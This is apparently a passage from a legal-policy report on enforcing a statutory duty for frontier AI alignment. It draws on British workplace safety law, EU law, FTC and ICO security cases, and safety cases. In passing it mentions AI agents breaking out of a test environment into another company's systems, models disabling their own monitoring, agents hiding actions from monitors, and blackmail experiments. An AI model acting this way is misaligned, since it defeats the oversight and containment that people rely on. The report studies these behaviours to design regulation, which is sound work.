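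The risk must be material, though. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope described this as a risk "which any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". The experts in *Exolum* all agreed that lowering the pressure was prudent if anyone suspected a leak. AI researchers agree much less about how likely a model is to escape human control, so a jury might hear respected specialists on both sides.

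Local Government Lawyer reports that in a 2011 case, *Tangerine*, the Court of Appeal treated foreseeability as part of deciding whether a material risk exists. A developer whose agents did something that no researcher had imagined would therefore have a good defence. Since July 2026, no developer could plausibly claim that no researcher had imagined agents breaking into another company's systems during a test.

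### Why the defendant has to prove it did enough

Once the prosecution has proved that people were exposed to a risk, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The employer need only show that this is more likely than not. But if the jury cannot decide whether it was reasonably practicable to do more, the employer loses, whereas in most criminal trials the accused gets the benefit of the doubt.

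In 1975 an MP asked the government to reverse this. Hansard (1975), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the minister, Harold Walker, refused because, to comply, defendants would already have had to consider which precautions were practicable.

The main challenge came from a Mr Davies, who ran a plant hire firm. A reversing digger had crushed one of his subcontractors to death, and he argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence, which is part of the right to a fair trial. In *Davies v. HSE* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted that the section limited that presumption, because a jury could convict a defendant despite having a reasonable doubt about his guilt, but it decided that the limit was justified. It reasoned that employers choose to go into business and so accept its regulation, and that the prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty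 and that people were at risk. The employer also knows what it did. If the prosecution had to prove what more was practicable, it might fail in the most complicated and serious cases, where only the defendant had the relevant expertise.

Two defendants raised the question again after a nursing home resident died from burns in a scalding bath. Their lawyers argued that HSE now had ample powers to investigate, and that expert witnesses routinely helped juries decide what was practicable. They also pointed out that the judges in *Davies* had relied partly on the absence of a prison sentence, but individuals could now be jailed for two years. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal refused to reopen the question because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, when prison sentences were already possible.

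The reasons in *Davies* mostly apply better to a frontier AI developer than they did to the owner of a plant hire firm. The developer has the model, the test records and much of the world's expertise on both. If a regulator had to prove which extra precaution would have worked, it would often have to rely on the developer's own staff.

But the judges also assumed that an employer could prove its defence without much difficulty. A developer can easily prove what it did, but it may be unable to prove that nothing more would have helped, because nobody knows. It would then lose because it has the burden of proof, and a court might find that harsher than anything in *Davies*, particularly if an individual faced prison.

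An American legislature could not simply copy section 40 into a criminal statute. The US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and *Davies* treated the failure to do what was practicable as part of the offence itself. The legislature could use civil penalties instead. It could also make it an offence to expose people to the risk, with reasonable practicability as a separate defence, since states may require defendants to prove defences of that kind. (European data protection law likewise expects companies to demonstrate their compliance.)

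### The European Commission's objection

The European Commission thought the British duty was too weak. A 1989 directive requires employers to keep their workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work" and doesn't mention practicability, so on its face the duty is absolute, like Clause A. The Commission sued Britain in 2005 for limiting the duty to what is reasonably practicable. It argued that an employer should remain responsible for any harmful event at work unless the event was exceptional or beyond the employer's control.

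The Commission lost *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). The European Court of Justice held that the directive did not require countries to make employers liable without fault. The Commission had also accepted that employers need not eliminate all risk, and that some risks are too small to need any precaution. It could not then explain clearly what the absolute duty required, apart from liability after an accident.

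A legislature that passed Clause A would have to answer the same question, and would probably end up with something close to Clause B. The judgment supports Clause B only modestly, because the Court ruled that the Commission had not proved its case, not that "reasonably practicable" was the right test.

### Working out what a precaution is worth

The usual test of what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", a phrase HSE still quotes in its guidance. The employer must therefore take a precaution even when the money, time and trouble somewhat outweigh the risk.

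Neither the courts nor HSE has set how large the disproportion must be. HSE lists rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors, under which costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that an AI system causes an accident that kills 50 people, an average of 0.005 deaths a year. A monitoring system that halved the risk for 20 years would prevent 0.05 expected deaths. At £2 million a death, this is worth £100,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must buy the monitoring system if it costs up to £1 million.

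The £2 million is close to the official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, and using that figure would raise the limit to about £1.13 million. A full calculation would also count injuries and other harm.

A chemical company can often estimate the chance of an explosion from records of valves, pipes and earlier accidents. A developer has no comparable record for a model that nobody has used before. Suppose specialists think the chance lies somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 a year:

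| Chance of the accident in a year | Expected deaths prevented over 20 years | Value at £2 million a death | Most the developer must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0005 | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | £10 million | £100 million |

The same law could therefore require the developer to spend £10,000 or £100 million. Using the middle row as a compromise would be a mistake. If the top and bottom rows were equally likely to be right, the average limit would be about £50 million, because the worst case accounts for nearly all the expected deaths.

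The burden of proof could decide the case. If the monitoring system cost £5 million, a developer that refused to buy it would have to persuade the court that the chance of the accident was below 1 in 2,000 a year, and it probably couldn't. If the regulator instead had to prove that the chance was higher than that, it would probably fail and the developer would win. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also counts uncertainty against the employer. It expects an employer that rejects a precaution to have used cautious figures or to justify the ones it chose. It warns that some estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or more, whereas the highest estimate in the monitoring example is 10,000 times the lowest.

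This approach can also demand too much. Suppose somebody claims that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people. That is eight expected deaths a year, and by the same arithmetic the developer would have to spend up to £1.6 billion to halve the risk. A court could dismiss the claim as fanciful under *Exolum*, but the word doesn't specify which risks count as fanciful. The developer may also have no idea whether the precaution would halve the risk or do nothing.

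British inspectors seldom have to do such calculations. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says they decide the great majority of cases by looking at established good practice, as agreed by industry, regulators and others. ("ALARP" stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The cost-benefit checklist says an employer cannot use a calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. For AI, a regulator could treat isolating an agent during a hacking test as good practice without estimating any probabilities. HSE uses more formal analysis for novel and very hazardous activities, where the missing numbers matter most.

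Another problem with Clause B is that it concerns departures from intentions, whereas the British Act concerns risks to people. A court applying the *Edwards* test needs a harm to weigh against the burden of preventing it, and there may be none if a chatbot answers in French when its developer intended English. The legislature should limit the clause to unintended behaviour that could cause injury, serious financial loss or some other listed harm.

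### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Clause B also measures the developer's steps against the state of the art, which can mean common practice, the best technology available, or the limit of scientific knowledge.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished these levels in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, about a new type of nuclear reactor. If a law refers to the generally accepted rules of technology, officials only have to find out what most practitioners do, but the law always lags behind new developments. A law that refers to the state of technology requires the most advanced methods that exist, even if few companies use them, but officials then have to take sides in disputes between engineers. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to the state of science and technology. The judges held that this requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to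 be necessary. If those precautions are not yet technically possible, the authorities must refuse the licence.

The European Court of Justice considered a similar phrase in another case between the Commission and Britain (C-300/95, 1997). Under a directive on defective products, a producer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when it put the product on the market. The test in the British version was whether a producer of similar products might be expected to discover the defect, and the Commission complained that this lowered the standard to normal industry practice. The Court agreed that the directive refers to the most advanced knowledge, not industry practice, but added that the knowledge must have been accessible. It dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would interpret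 their law differently.

In *Kalkar* the phrase determined which precautions a company must take, while in the product case it determined which dangers a company should have known about. A developer could have very advanced knowledge of a danger and still have no way to remedy it.

To see how the choice would change Clause B, suppose most developers check their agents by reading a small sample of their actions. One company sells a program that monitors every action and blocks suspicious ones. A new paper then shows that some agents can hide their actions from this program, and nobody has found a remedy.

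If "state of the art" means common practice, a developer complies by reading samples. If it means the best available technology, the developer needs the monitoring program unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. If it means the limit of scientific knowledge, the developer must also take the paper into account and, under the *Kalkar* approach, could not release this kind of agent until somebody solved the problem.

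Common practice is the easiest meaning of "reasonably practicable" to prove in court and the least useful for safety, because all the developers could be careless. English courts have reduced that danger by expecting more from companies that know more. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court considered whether knitting companies in Derbyshire and Nottingham were liable for workers' hearing loss from noise of 85 to 90 decibels. It held that ordinary employers could rely until the late 1980s on official guidance that treated levels below 90 decibels as acceptable, but that two large companies that understood the danger better were liable from 1985. A developer with its own alignment researchers would be more like those two companies.

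In Clause B, "state of the art" should probably mean the best available technology. That would fit the definition in the EU code of practice, and a court could identify the technology by asking which methods somebody has already used successfully. The limit of scientific knowledge is a better measure of the dangers a developer should know about. The clause could use both measures if it stated them separately. As drafted, it requires the developer only to have "regard" to the state of the art and to take "reasonably practicable" steps, so it could not produce the *Kalkar* result.

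### What if no known method is good enough?

Suppose a developer has used every known method and its new model still sometimes disables its own monitoring software. On one reading, Clause B excuses the developer, because the clause requires practicable steps, the developer has taken them all, and the law should not punish people for failing to do the impossible. In *Tangerine*, Lord Justice Hughes doubted that an employer could practicably take steps against a danger that nobody could foresee. The developer knows about the danger but not how to prevent it, but its lawyers would make the same kind of argument.

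On the other reading, keeping the model off the market is a practicable step. The developer may be unable to make the model aligned, but it can always decide not to release it, so the duty never requires the impossible. The 1989 directive on workplace safety supports this reading, because its principles put avoiding risks before evaluating the ones that employers cannot avoid. The *Exolum* case does too. Nobody could have made the clamp safe before finding out what was wrong with it, but the company could have lowered the pressure before digging.

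The cost of waiting would still count under the *Edwards* test. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 a year and the accident would kill 5,000 people. A six-month delay would avoid 25 expected deaths, a benefit valued at £50 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to wait even if the delay cost it up to £500 million.

HSE's checklist would make it hard for a developer to inflate that cost. A company that only postpones production may count the cost of the delay, but not the entire value of the postponed output. A developer could fairly reply that sales it lost to a competitor during those six months might never return. The checklist also excludes costs to other people, so the court would ignore patients who had to wait for a useful medical model. That exclusion makes sense for guard rails on a machine, but is much more contentious for a technology that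 might save lives.

Some risks are too high for a company to justify by the cost of reducing them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The risk in the bottom row of the table, 1 in 100, is 50 times that limit. If that figure were right, a developer that had spent its £100 million would still have to reduce the risk further or stop.

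A court could adopt either reading of Clause B. The second seems closer to the clause's purpose, but judges usually resolve real ambiguity in a penal law in the defendant's favour. The legislature should therefore add an explicit sentence, such as "If these steps do not reduce the risk of serious harm to a tolerable level, the provider shall not release or operate the model."

The obvious objection is that nobody could prove that a frontier model's risk was below a limit such as 1 in 5,000, so the sentence might amount to a ban on new models. People who want a pause in AI development would welcome this, but others would object that a regulator had imposed a ban that the legislature never debated. *Kalkar* partly supports their objection, because the German judges held that the basic decision for or against nuclear power belonged to parliament. The judges also accepted that citizens must live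 with some remaining uncertainty, since a law that demanded absolute safety would rule out almost every technology. A legislature that wanted to permit frontier AI could set a less demanding limit or accept weaker evidence than a calculated probability.

### Safety cases

A safety case can provide such evidence, and Schuett and colleagues propose that developers submit one before deployment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case has to argue that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, which is less than proving that it could never cause harm. The company, not the regulator, has to write the argument, and the law can require it before anything has gone wrong.

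Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after a disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers started a pump from which colleagues had removed a safety valve for maintenance. Leaking gas exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 requiring operators to show that their platforms were safe, not just follow detailed rules. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator needed a safety case that HSE had accepted. The nuclear industry already used similar documents.

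*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases in decisions about whether to develop or deploy a frontier model. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring them for training runs. Such a requirement would apply well before release, but it would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in only if it also applied to testing.

As an example, a safety case for an AI office agent might claim that it will not leak confidential files. The developer could support this with three pieces of evidence:

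- security engineers tried to send files out of the agent's network and failed;
- a monitoring program caught 98 of 100 leaks that staff had staged;
- the agent did not try to leak a file in 1,000 test runs.

Only the last of these is about alignment, and it is the weakest, since the agent might behave differently when it is not being tested. A sensible developer would therefore rely mainly on the network and the monitoring program. This argument is good while the agent is confined to an office network, but much weaker if customers want it to send emails and browse the web.

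Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors and that a careful one would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. AI developers have a commercial reason to reach the same conclusion about their systems, even without decades of safe operation.

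The regulator therefore needs staff who can challenge the argument, and the power to reject it. But even a poor safety case could be useful in court. Under a reverse burden, the developer would rely on the safety case to show that it had considered every practicable precaution. The law could require the document to list each precaution the developer had rejected, with its cost and the reason for rejecting it. If the developer had rejected the £5 million monitoring system because it estimated the chance of an accident at 1 in a million, it would have to defend that estimate at trial.

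## How have open-ended data security duties been enforced?

Data security law provides the best available evidence of how a vague technical duty works in practice. Companies in America and Europe have to keep personal data "reasonably" or "appropriately" secure, but neither word specifies which precautions to take. Regulators have enforced these duties mainly against companies that lacked precautions specialists already considered basic, such as a firewall or a password that is hard to guess. A regulator could enforce Clause B in the same way. But few precautions against misalignment are that well established, and most of those only restrict what a misaligned model can do, without making it aligned.

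### How a ban on unfairness became a security duty

The United States has no general federal law on data security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on the FTC Act of 1914, which has banned unfair and deceptive practices since 1938. The ban on unfair practices applies even to a company that made no promises about data security.

Congress chose not to list unfair practices in the law. In 1914 a Senate committee thought that if it listed 20, businesses could easily invent more, according to the Third Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on hotel data security, *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Congress added a test in 1994, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Hotel guests can't inspect the hotel's computers, so a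 security case mostly depends on how likely the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent.

The FTC's first security cases, from 2002, accused companies of breaking their promises about security. A few years later, it began to treat poor security as unfair in itself. DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), a study from the Atlantic Council think tank's research group, examined 47 of the cases the FTC brought between 2002 and 2024. Typically, the FTC published a complaint listing a company's failings. The company then agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement that usually lasts 20 years, without admitting to breaking the law.

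Courts seldom tested the FTC's view of what was reasonable. *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC* (Milch and Bieler, 2020) found that companies had consented to all but one of the FTC's security orders since 2002. Other companies had to learn what the FTC expected by reading its complaints.

In those complaints, the FTC usually argued that the company should have known about the danger and could have fixed it cheaply. For example, it alleged that the clothing company Guess left its website open to a type of attack that experts had warned about since at least 1997. Nine of the complaints concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. The FTC also cited earlier incidents at other companies and noted when free or inexpensive tools would have solved the problem.

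The FTC's expectations changed as specialists learned more. DFRLab found four complaints from 2008 to 2011 in which the FTC criticised companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. In 2016 the FTC published a post suggesting that organisations rethink this practice, because research indicated that it did not improve security, and the FTC did not repeat the criticism in later complaints. Multi-factor login, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, appeared only in complaints from 2022 onwards. A fixed list of precautions written in 2008 would have required regular password changes and omitted multi-factor login.

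### A hotel group that used "micros" as its password

Hackers broke into the network of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card details in readable text. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the system's developer. Another hotel connected to the network with an operating system that had not received a security update in more than three years.

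Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case because the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required. The Third Circuit refused. It applied the less strict vagueness test for civil laws that regulate business, which is met if a company could foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline but said the Constitution does not require a law to eliminate them.

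Wyndham was not a borderline case on the facts the FTC alleged. The FTC claimed that the company had no firewalls at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones. The judges added that Wyndham should have realised the danger at least after the second attack.

Earlier FTC publications counted against Wyndham. A 2007 FTC guidebook recommended firewalls, strong passwords and prompt security updates. The FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, contained five allegations much like those against Wyndham, and the judges printed the two sets side by side. They considered consent orders much less useful as notice, because they govern one company's future conduct and involve no admission of liability. The judges recognised that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read FTC complaints, but Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of them.

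An AI developer facing a large fine under Clause B could distinguish its case from Wyndham's in two ways. First, Wyndham had insisted that the courts, not the FTC, should interpret the law. If the judges had been deferring to the FTC's interpretation, they might have had to ask whether Wyndham could have known that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", a stricter test. Second, the judges did not know whether Wyndham would face any penalty, and they noted that severe civil penalties may require clearer notice.

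The judges also did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, because at that stage they had to assume the FTC's allegations were true. Wyndham settled later in 2015 without paying a fine.

### The order the court could not enforce

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005, somebody violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The program let other users download a file with personal information about 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and then offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD declined, and the next year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

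The FTC brought a case against LabMD in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it because the FTC had not shown that LabMD's data security failings had caused substantial injury to consumers or were likely to. The FTC's commissioners overruled the judge in 2016 and ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the FTC's order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's neglect had been an unfair practice, so its ruling concerned the remedy and not the underlying duty. The order required LabMD to replace its whole security programme with a reasonable one, but did not prohibit any particular practice.

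The judges imagined how the FTC would enforce the order. If the FTC complained that LabMD's new programme lacked some measure, "x", an expert for LabMD would testify that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC would disagree. The order would not help a judge choose between them, so the FTC could not prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard for punishing someone who disobeys an order. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, and the court would end up managing the company.

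The Eleventh Circuit thought a narrower order would have been easy to enforce, such as one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

*LabMD* is consistent with *Wyndham* because a court can decide afterwards that a company should have had a firewall, but an order that threatens further penalties has to specify what the company must do. An order that a developer maintain "a programme reasonably designed to keep its models aligned" would fail for the same reason as the order against LabMD. One expert might testify that the developer must inspect its models' internal computations, and another that such inspections are too unreliable to require. If the order instead required the developer to keep its agents off the public internet during hacking tests, a judge could check compliance by reading the network records.

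### More specific orders

The FTC changed its standard order in 2019, partly because of *LabMD*. To address the problems in each complaint, new orders required specific safeguards such as encryption, yearly staff training or a system for installing security updates. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and the FTC could reject an assessor who did poor work. A senior officer had to certify each year that the company was complying.

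Milch and Bieler noticed that the word "reasonable" had almost disappeared from the security requirements in these orders. The orders instead required each company to have a security programme that included the listed safeguards "at a minimum". They doubted that this was much clearer, because a company that did everything on the list might still not have done enough. If the FTC demanded an additional measure, the two sides would again call rival experts.

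They are probably right about measures that an order doesn't list. But if an order requires encryption and the company has not encrypted its data, the FTC has a simple case. The list is therefore useful even though the words "at a minimum" add little that a court could enforce.

Recent cases follow the same pattern. In January 2025 the FTC accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy of failing to use multi-factor login, monitor threats or secure connections to customers' data, despite advertising "award-winning security". Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GoDaddy and Provides Guidance on Security Practices* lists other alleged failures, such as not managing security updates. On 5 June 2026 the FTC approved a final order against Illuminate Education, a school software company, over the data of more than 10 million students, the law firm Alston & Bird reported. According to Akin Gump's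 *FTC's Illuminate Education Order Serves as a Data Deletion Reminder*, Illuminate's alleged failures included leaving sensitive data unencrypted and keeping old accounts open.

An order against Illusory, a company that transfers digital assets between blockchains, requires "a way to quickly pause or limit" its system, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Hackers had exploited a fault in the company's software in 2022, causing losses of more than $100 million. The same requirement would also suit AI agents, and an inspector could check a developer's compliance by asking it to stop an agent.

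### From reasonable security to a detailed rule

Congress gave the FTC the power to make security rules for financial companies. The FTC's original Safeguards Rule took effect in 2003 and mostly required companies to assess their risks and adopt suitable safeguards. The FTC amended the rule in 2021, and the main changes took effect in June 2023. Companies now have to encrypt customer information, use multi-factor login and put a qualified person in charge of security. Companies that don't monitor their systems continuously must also test them with an attempted break-in every year and scan for weaknesses every six months. Some of these duties do not apply to companies that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers.

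The rule still leaves some discretion. For example, the person in charge of security can give written approval for an equivalent to multi-factor login, and the whole programme must suit the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC's move from a general rule to a detailed one roughly follows the path from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI, but it took 20 years. AI developers may replace their methods several times in that period.

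If a 20-year FTC order from 2010 had required a company to change its passwords regularly, the company might have kept doing so long after the FTC had decided it was pointless. A regulator for AI should therefore be able to update its orders, and should give them shorter terms. The Illuminate and Illusory orders last ten years.

### Why a first offence may cost little

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first unfair practice. As the Eleventh Circuit explained, it can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an existing order or knowingly breaks certain FTC rules. In 2018 the maximum was $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. A company that ignored an order for 100 days could owe about $4.1 million.

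The Safeguards Rule does not fill this gap, because the FTC made it under a separate financial privacy law that does not let the agency seek civil penalties for a first violation. The Supreme Court weakened the FTC further in 2021, when it held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not recover consumers' money through its power to seek injunctions.

An advantage of this system for an open-ended duty is that a company receives specific instructions before it faces a penalty, so it can hardly complain about a lack of notice. But the system also makes *Wyndham* a weaker precedent for Clause B, because the court accepted a low level of notice in a case where no fine was likely.

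The disadvantage is that a company has less reason to be careful before the FTC investigates it. This may be tolerable for a hotel chain, because customers' banks can refund fraudulent charges and the chain can improve its security. For a very capable AI model, the first failure could be the disaster that the law was meant to prevent. A legislature could compromise by allowing a fine for a first offence only if the developer had failed to take a precaution that the regulator had already published. For other first offences, the regulator would begin with a specific order.

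### Appropriate security in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European regulators can fine a company for a first offence, even though the duty is just as open-ended. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR mainly binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, and Article 24 requires the controller to adopt appropriate technical and organisational measures. Under both articles, the controller must be able to demonstrate that it has complied. Article 32 requires the controller to decide which measures are appropriate by considering the state of the art, the cost of the measure, how it uses the data, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article lists encryption and regular testing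 as examples, but requires them only where they are appropriate.

Clause B resembles Article 32 because both are duties of effort that refer to the state of the art and take account of cost. A company that breaches Article 32 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice as high for a breach of Article 5.

The European Court of Justice interpreted these articles after an attack on Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the agency's systems and that personal data on millions of people had appeared online. Many of them sued because they feared someone would misuse their data, according to *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data* (2023) by SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

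In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, December 2023), the European Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inappropriate. But the controller must prove that they were appropriate, and national courts must examine the measures in substance, as *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) explains. A judge therefore cannot simply accept a certificate or a written policy. The Court also held that a controller cannot avoid paying damages just because criminals carried out the attack, and must show that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

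The burden of proof resembles the one in British workplace safety law, although *VB* was a claim for compensation, not a prosecution. The same Court held in *Deutsche Wohnen*, another case from December 2023, that regulators can fine a controller only if it broke the GDPR intentionally or negligently.

If courts treated Clause B the same way, one harmful act by a model would not prove that its developer had broken the law. The developer would still have to produce evidence of the precautions it took and explain why they were appropriate.

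### British and European fines

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), usually announces or privately notifies a proposed fine before it hears the company's response. Five of its largest security cases ended with much smaller fines than it first proposed:

| Company and year of fine | Proposed fine | Final fine | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2020 | £183.4 million | £20 million | No multi-factor login on some remote accounts, excessive access, too little testing |
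| Marriott, 2020 | £99.2 million | £18.4 million | Poor monitoring of databases and administrators' accounts, some data unencrypted |
| Advanced, 2025 | £6.09 million | £3.07 million | Gaps in multi-factor login, incomplete scanning for weaknesses, poor management of updates |
| 23andMe, 2025 | £4.59 million | £2.31 million | No compulsory multi-factor login, weak password rules, poor detection of attacks |
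| Capita, 2025 | £45 million | £14 million | Poorly controlled administrators' accounts, slow response to an alert, too little testing |

In the British Airways case, an attacker entered the network in 2018 through a supplier's employee's account, which did not have multi-factor authentication. The attacker found an administrator's password stored in plain text and changed the airline's website so that it copied customers' card details to another site. British Airways learned of the attack from an outsider more than two months later. The ICO concluded that the airline could have taken several precautions without excessive cost or technical difficulty, and that some were available in the Microsoft software it already used.

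In March 2023 an employee of Capita, an outsourcing company, downloaded a malicious file, and Capita's system raised an alert within ten minutes. The company took 58 hours to isolate the device, although its own target for responding was one hour. By then the attackers had moved through the network, and they stole information about 6.6 million people. Capita had also been warned several times, after tests, about the weakness in its administrators' accounts. The ICO could find this inadequate without defining perfect security, because it could compare what Capita did with what the company had known and planned.

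The ICO found a breach in all five cases, so its 89% reduction of the British Airways fine doesn't mean that the duty was too vague to enforce. When it reduced fines, it considered the companies' arguments and what they had done to limit the harm, and in 2020 it took some account of the pandemic. Advanced and Capita also agreed not to appeal. But the reductions make it hard for a company to predict what a breach will cost, and they weaken the threat of a very large fine.

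Regulators can also act when no attacker is involved. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million for storing some users' passwords in readable text on its internal systems and failing to properly report or document the problem. The regulator did not find that outsiders had obtained the passwords. Similarly, an AI regulator could penalise a developer that ran dangerous tests without isolating its agents, even if no agent escaped.

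In January 2026 France's regulator, the CNIL, fined the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free a total of €42 million after a 2024 attack, partly because the login checks for staff connecting remotely to their networks were too weak.

### The failures regulators relied on

The same few omissions appear repeatedly on both sides of the Atlantic. DFRLab found the word "reasonable" in 44 of the 47 FTC complaints it studied and classified the failures in each. The table compares its main categories with the five British fines:

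| Failure | FTC complaints, out of 44 | British fines |
|---|---|---|
| Storing personal data unencrypted | 20 | Marriott |
| Leaving well-known or foreseeable software weaknesses open | 17 | Advanced |
| Poor control or monitoring of network access | 14 | British Airways, Marriott, Capita |
| Too little testing or auditing | 11 | British Airways, Capita |
| Weak passwords | 10 | 23andMe |
| Late or missing security updates | 5 | Advanced |
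| No multi-factor login | 3 | British Airways, Advanced, 23andMe |

The FTC figures are counts of allegations, most of which companies settled without admitting. In many complaints, the FTC lists several failures and claims that they were unreasonable "taken together", so it is unclear whether any one of them would have been enough alone. Wyndham also objected to this, but the Third Circuit replied that other companies can still learn from such a complaint that they might be liable.

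An investigator can check almost everything in the table without judging the company's security as a whole. For example, they can check whether the card numbers were readable, and when an update was released and installed. Testing is less clear-cut because experts may disagree about how much is enough, but several of these companies had done hardly any relevant testing.

Courts and regulators have rarely had to decide whether a careful company with modern defences had done enough. Regulators choose which cases to bring and have little reason to bring one they might lose. We therefore know much less about how an open-ended duty applies to a company that took security seriously and still failed than about how it applies to a careless one. Frontier AI developers often claim to be careful.

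### How often regulators act

Most failures lead to no penalty. The ICO receives roughly 10,000 reports of personal data breaches a year, and in 2025 it announced fewer than ten fines for poor security, or less than one per 1,000 reports. The comparison is rough because investigations take years, and many reports concern minor mistakes such as an email sent to the wrong person. The FTC also brings few cases. The 47 in DFRLab's study amount to about two a year for the entire American economy, although the study excluded some types of security case.

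Regulators also tend to act only after an attack has exposed the weakness. They would probably not have noticed a hotel with the same password as Wyndham's if nobody had guessed it. The GDPR requires controllers to report most breaches to regulators within 72 hours, but this helps only if the company notices the breach. Attackers entered the systems of the hotel group Starwood in 2014, and nobody noticed until 2018, two years after Marriott bought the group.

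A regulator of frontier AI would supervise perhaps a dozen companies, so it could inspect all of them before anything went wrong. The FTC and the ICO could never do that, because they supervise millions.

### Which alignment precautions are as well known?

The FTC's usual arguments provide a test for any proposed precaution, which is whether experts had publicly warned of the danger, whether something similar had already happened, and whether a remedy was available at a reasonable cost.

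Isolating AI agents during hacking tests easily meets this standard. Since the Hugging Face break-in, every frontier developer has known that agents can leave a test environment, and ordinary network engineering can prevent it. A developer that let this happen again by the same route would have been on notice that its security could be found inadequate, as Wyndham was after the second attack on its systems.

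Restricting an agent's permissions to what its task requires also passes this test. An agent that writes reports from one folder seldom needs a password for the others. Security specialists have long applied the same principle to employees, and eight complaints in DFRLab's study criticised companies for ignoring it. Keeping logs of an agent's actions, reading the alerts and having a reliable way to stop the agent are equally conventional.

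These precautions limit what a misaligned model can do, but they don't give it better aims. Clause B would still cover them, because it requires steps to prevent a model from "acting against" the relevant intentions, and a blocked model does not complete the unwanted action. A law meant to produce aligned models would therefore produce mostly well-guarded ones.

Methods that try to change a model's behaviour are harder to classify as known precautions. Nearly all leading developers train their chatbots on people's ratings of answers, so a developer that skipped it would be unusual. But nobody can say how much this training reduces the risk that a model will deceive people or evade oversight. It might turn out like regular password changes, a common practice that the FTC enforced for years and then abandoned. Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed that written instructions are not reliable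 either.

Testing a model for misaligned behaviour before release is a partly established precaution. The EU code of practice calls for it and leading developers already do it, so a regulator could easily prove a case against a developer that ran no such tests. Proving that a developer's tests were inadequate would be much harder, because specialists disagree about what makes a test good. Inspecting a model's internal computations is less established. Researchers have made progress, but no method reliably reveals what a model is trying to do.

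A court applying Clause B today could therefore enforce duties to contain and monitor agents and to do at least some testing, but it could not yet decide with much confidence that a developer had used the wrong training method.

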